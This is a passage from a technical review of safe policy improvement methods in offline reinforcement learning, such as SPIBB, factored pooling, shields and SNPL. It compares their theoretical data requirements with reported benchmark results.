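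For these random MDPs, with 50 states, N∧ = 10 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an L1 distance of 2.9. Two distributions can never be more than 2 apart, so the theory doesn't rule out any loss in this case. Laroche and colleagues remark that the theory predicts the losses in the worst runs, because it only guarantees a policy approximately as good as the baseline. This overstates the theory, which doesn't imply that the losses will be small.

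Their last experiment used a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and velocities. No state occurs twice in such a setting, so they replaced exact counts with a sum of similarities. A recorded use of the same action adds 1 if it happened in exactly the same state, less if it happened nearby, and nothing beyond a certain distance. A neural network estimated the values of the actions. Without a threshold on this sum, the learned policies were much worse than the baseline on average. With a threshold of 1, they beat the baseline on average, but the mean of the worst 10% of runs exceeded the baseline's only at thresholds of 8 or more.

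A user who cares about the average would therefore choose a different threshold from one who cares about bad runs. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) describes the same trade-off for its own algorithm, where lowering N∧ gives more improvement but less confidence and safety. The threshold may not need to be very precise. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), where the learner estimates the baseline from the data, SPIBB's performance was stable over a wide range of settings, although there was sometimes a trade-off between a higher average and less variation.

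However, finding such a range in these experiments required running the learned policies in the simulated environment, often thousands of times. Someone with only a fixed set of records can't do that, and the formulas for N∧ don't help either, since they give values in the millions.

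## What later studies show about practical use

Someone who already runs SPIBB can use the new bounds to state a smaller possible loss for the same policy at a given threshold. Leaving aside the estimated improvement, the two-successor bound lowers this loss by about a quarter on the 25-state grid and by almost three quarters on Resource Gathering, which has 376 states. Alternatively, the user can keep the stated loss and lower the threshold. At the thresholds people actually use, though, the stated loss is still too large to be informative. The guarantee therefore can't give decision-makers the confidence to switch to a new policy, which is the purpose Simão (2023) describes in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

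### What the user still has to assume

The bounds apply to a finite list of states and actions that the user knows in advance. *Deep SPI* (2025), which works with learned world models, says that standard methods for safe policy improvement don't learn how to represent states. It also says that bounds that must hold at every state-action pair are typically intractable in complex settings. SPIBB's threshold partly avoids this second problem.

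The environment must also stay the same. If the river in Wet Chicken runs faster next year, a guarantee computed from this year's records doesn't apply to next year's trips. Engelen and colleagues list separate lines of work on changing environments, on states the agent can only partly observe, and on several agents acting together.

SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities, which the user may not have if people made the recorded decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes address this in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* by using the observed frequency of each action in each state. Their guarantee then has an additional loss of

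(2Rmax/(1−γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4·log(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where Rmax is the largest possible reward in one step, n is the number of recorded trajectories, and the failure probability rises by 2δ′. No choice of N∧ reduces this term. On the grid, with δ′ = 0.05, it is about 500/√n, so keeping it below 0.1 would take 25 million trajectories. The required number also grows linearly with |S||A|, so a user who has to estimate the baseline loses the logarithmic growth that the new bounds offer.

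Estimating the baseline did much less harm in their experiments than this suggests. On random MDPs with 50 states, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one, although its bad runs were worse on small data sets. With 10,000 recorded transitions from the simulated helicopter, where the baseline scores 2.27, SPIBB averaged 3.34 with the true baseline and 2.97 with a neural network's estimate of it. With 3,000 transitions, the averages were 2.85 and 2.29, so SPIBB with the estimate hardly improved on the baseline.

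### Using knowledge about the environment

Another way to reduce the data needed is to let one sample count for several state-action pairs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) applies this idea to states that consist of several features. In one example, a controller heats three rooms in a row. The first room's next temperature depends on the first two rooms but not on the third, so the controller can learn to predict it from all records with the same temperatures in the first two rooms.

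Their guarantee replaces 2^|S| with 2 to the number of values that a single feature can take, but multiplies the number of samples required by the square of the number of features. In their SysAdmin benchmark, a ring of eight machines with 256 states, 2^256 becomes 2², and the extra factor is 8² = 64. Each feature in the benchmark has only two values, so its random step is already a two-way choice and needs no auxiliary states. Their proof bounds the errors of single moves and then relies on SPIBB's argument about merged steps, so it appears to have the same gap as the proof by Wienhöft and colleagues.

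In the Taxi benchmark, which has 500 states, the factored algorithm improved on the baseline from 20 trajectories, while ordinary SPIBB needed 50. These were the results with 50 trajectories:

| Method | Mean | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.91 | −27.09 |
| SPIBB | −24.36 | −26.54 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.94 | −9.72 |
| Optimising on the factored model, no safeguard | 5.56 | −4.71 |

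The method without a safeguard did best on both measures here. It fell below the baseline with only a few trajectories, so the safeguard helped there, but most of the gain in this table comes from knowing the structure.

Factored SPIBB can also improve a baseline that always takes the same action in each state, because it can learn about an action from other states that share the relevant features. Ordinary SPIBB can't, because the data for each state include only the baseline's action. In SysAdmin, only the factored methods improved on such a baseline.

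All of this requires the user to know which features affect which. Simão and Spaan, in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), say this may be impractical and combine the algorithm with methods that learn the structure from data.

Engelen and colleagues use a different kind of knowledge, which the user supplies by labeling every transition with a formula containing unknown parameters. In their version of Gridworld, a move goes in the chosen direction with probability p and in each of the other three with probability (1−p)/3, where p is the same everywhere. The algorithm adds up the samples of all state-action pairs with identical labels and compares the total with the threshold N∧. If all 100 pairs have the same labels and N∧ is 200, then 200 recorded moves anywhere on the board bring every pair to the threshold.

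Two actions share counts only if the labels of their whole distributions match. Actions that have one probability in common but differ in the others keep separate counts, even though the data for one contain some information about the other.

Their second technique removes actions before the learner uses any data. For each state, it computes the total reward the agent can secure even if every random step turns out as badly as possible. If an action can't reach this value even when every step turns out as well as possible, no optimal policy uses it. In one example, the agent can secure 0, but one action leads to states worth at most −191 and −195, so the algorithm removes it. SPIBB alone would have to keep such an action if there were little data on it.

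A third technique compares actions for all possible parameter values at once. For example, it could show that an action that succeeds with probability p is better than one that needs two such successes in a row, whatever p is. But it is currently too slow. On Gridworld, one solver took six hours to establish that it couldn't remove a single state-action pair, and another stopped without an answer after twelve hours.

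They tested the first two techniques on five benchmarks with 1,024 runs each:

| Benchmark | States | Actions | Parameters | Pooling samples helped | Removing actions helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | Yes | No |

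Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in Gridworld and rock-paper-scissors, and removing actions reduced it by a factor of up to about 100. Taxi was the only benchmark where both methods had an effect, and combining them worked best there. For comparison, the beta bound roughly halved the data needed in Gridworld.

However, pooling made bad runs worse in Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors. The CVaR sometimes fell below the baseline, and it fell further with pooling than without. Engelen and colleagues explain that with pooling, one wrong estimate affects many state-action pairs at once. In rock-paper-scissors, raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the effect and kept the savings.

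In rock-paper-scissors, the beta bound gives an allowed loss ζ of 41.36 for the lower threshold and 19.09 for the higher one. The game has 20 rounds, each scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the opponent picks one move with probability 0.4 and the others with 0.3 each. The best reply therefore earns 0.1 per round on average and the worst loses 0.1, so the average scores of any two policies differ by at most about 4. Both allowed losses are larger than this, so the guarantee rules out no policy, even with pooling and the best available bound.

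To use these methods, the user has to know the rewards, which transitions are possible and, for pooling, which probabilities are equal. If the user wrongly declares two probabilities equal, more data won't correct the error, because the pooled estimate converges to a weighted average of the two.

### Safe compared with what?

All the methods so far compare the new policy with a baseline, so the baseline itself has to be acceptable. In 2026, after the new bounds were available, Galesloot and colleagues wrote that a tight guarantee still takes a prohibitive amount of data. They limit the danger directly by adding a shield, which forbids actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state.

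The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The algorithm puts an interval around each estimated transition probability. For a grid with 64 states, four actions and three outcomes per action, the interval extends about 0.22 either side of the estimate after 100 samples of a state-action pair. After three samples, it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. For each action, the algorithm computes the probability of reaching a target state before any unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest choices afterwards. It forbids the action if the probability of failure could reach a limit θ.

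SPIBB then runs with the remaining actions. The shield also changes the baseline by removing forbidden actions and spreading their probability equally over the others. This weakens the original guarantee, because SPIBB's proof assumes that the policy it copies produced the data, and the shielded baseline did not.

The safety guarantee is also limited because, to keep the computation manageable, Galesloot and colleagues ignore risks that the agent has already taken. Suppose an action drops the agent into a hole 19% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was, and the agent also has a perfectly safe route to the goal. With θ = 0.2 and accurate estimates, the shield allows this action because the agent could take the safe route afterwards. But a policy that tries the action up to ten times in a row falls into the hole with probability 88%.

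If no action in a state meets the limit, the implementation allows the actions that come closest to meeting it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, which probably happens often on small data sets, where the intervals are wide. The implementation also centres its intervals on estimates that are shifted towards equal probabilities. In the random MDPs, an outcome that occurred in all of 100 samples gets an estimate of only 0.90. Hoeffding's inequality, which sets the width, applies to intervals centred on the observed frequency, so the stated confidence of 90% needs a further argument.

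They ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, with baselines estimated from the data:

| Benchmark | States | N∧ | θ | SPIBB with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 3 | 0.2 | Average slightly below zero on small data sets, but better than without the shield |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 7 | 0.2 | Average above zero |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 3 | 0.2 | Policies almost never below zero |
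| Pacman | 117,649 | 3 | 0.01 | Mean of the worst 1% of runs above the unshielded average at every data set size |

The shield helped most on small data sets. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, the shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. With enough data, the versions with and without a shield performed about equally well. Some of the shield's advantage comes from the list of unsafe states, which ordinary SPIBB doesn't get.

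In these benchmarks, only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a policy with a negative score sometimes enters one. A policy can also enter unsafe states and still have a positive score if it reaches the goal often enough. The scores therefore show that the shield prevents the worst policies, but not how often the remaining ones enter unsafe states.

The Pacman experiment also shows a large gap between theory and practice. It used a threshold of 3 samples per state-action pair, while the two-successor bound requires 39 million for an MDP of this size with Vmax = 1 and ζ = δ = 0.1. The original bound requires about 2,700 times as many as the two-successor bound.

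### Testing candidate policies directly

Wienhöft, Engelen, Galesloot and their colleagues ran all their experiments in simulated environments. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, used data from a randomised experiment on text messages at a large consumer technology company. They wanted a policy for choosing which of two treatments each person gets, without lowering user retention or raising message costs by more than 50%.

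Their method needs no model of transitions. It estimates how a candidate policy would perform from the users whose treatment matched the policy's choice. Each of these users is counted twice, because every user had an even chance of either treatment. A confidence bound on this estimate shows whether the candidate is safe.

Cho and colleagues had 2,949 candidates, so some would look good by chance. Widening every bound to allow for all the candidates makes it hard to approve any. They instead add random noise while choosing a shortlist of at most ten, which limits how much any single user can influence the choice. The final bounds are at least a quarter narrower because they only have to allow for the shortlist, plus a small correction for using the same data twice.

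With 12,000 observations and an error limit of 10%, the method approved a policy in 99.3% of 300 simulated repetitions, compared with at most 34% for the alternatives. None of the approved policies broke the limits, according to estimates used in place of the true values. However, the full data set had about 1.2 million observations, most of which were used to construct the candidate policies.

Here the guarantee excludes bad policies with a realistic amount of data, but the problem is much easier because each user gets only one decision, which doesn't affect what happens to anyone later. In an MDP, a recorded trajectory has to match the candidate policy at every step. If the baseline picks one of two actions at random, only one trajectory in 1,024 matches a given deterministic policy for ten steps, and about one in a million for twenty. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline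 Policy* gives the exponential growth in the variance of estimates based on such matches as a reason for using SPIBB.
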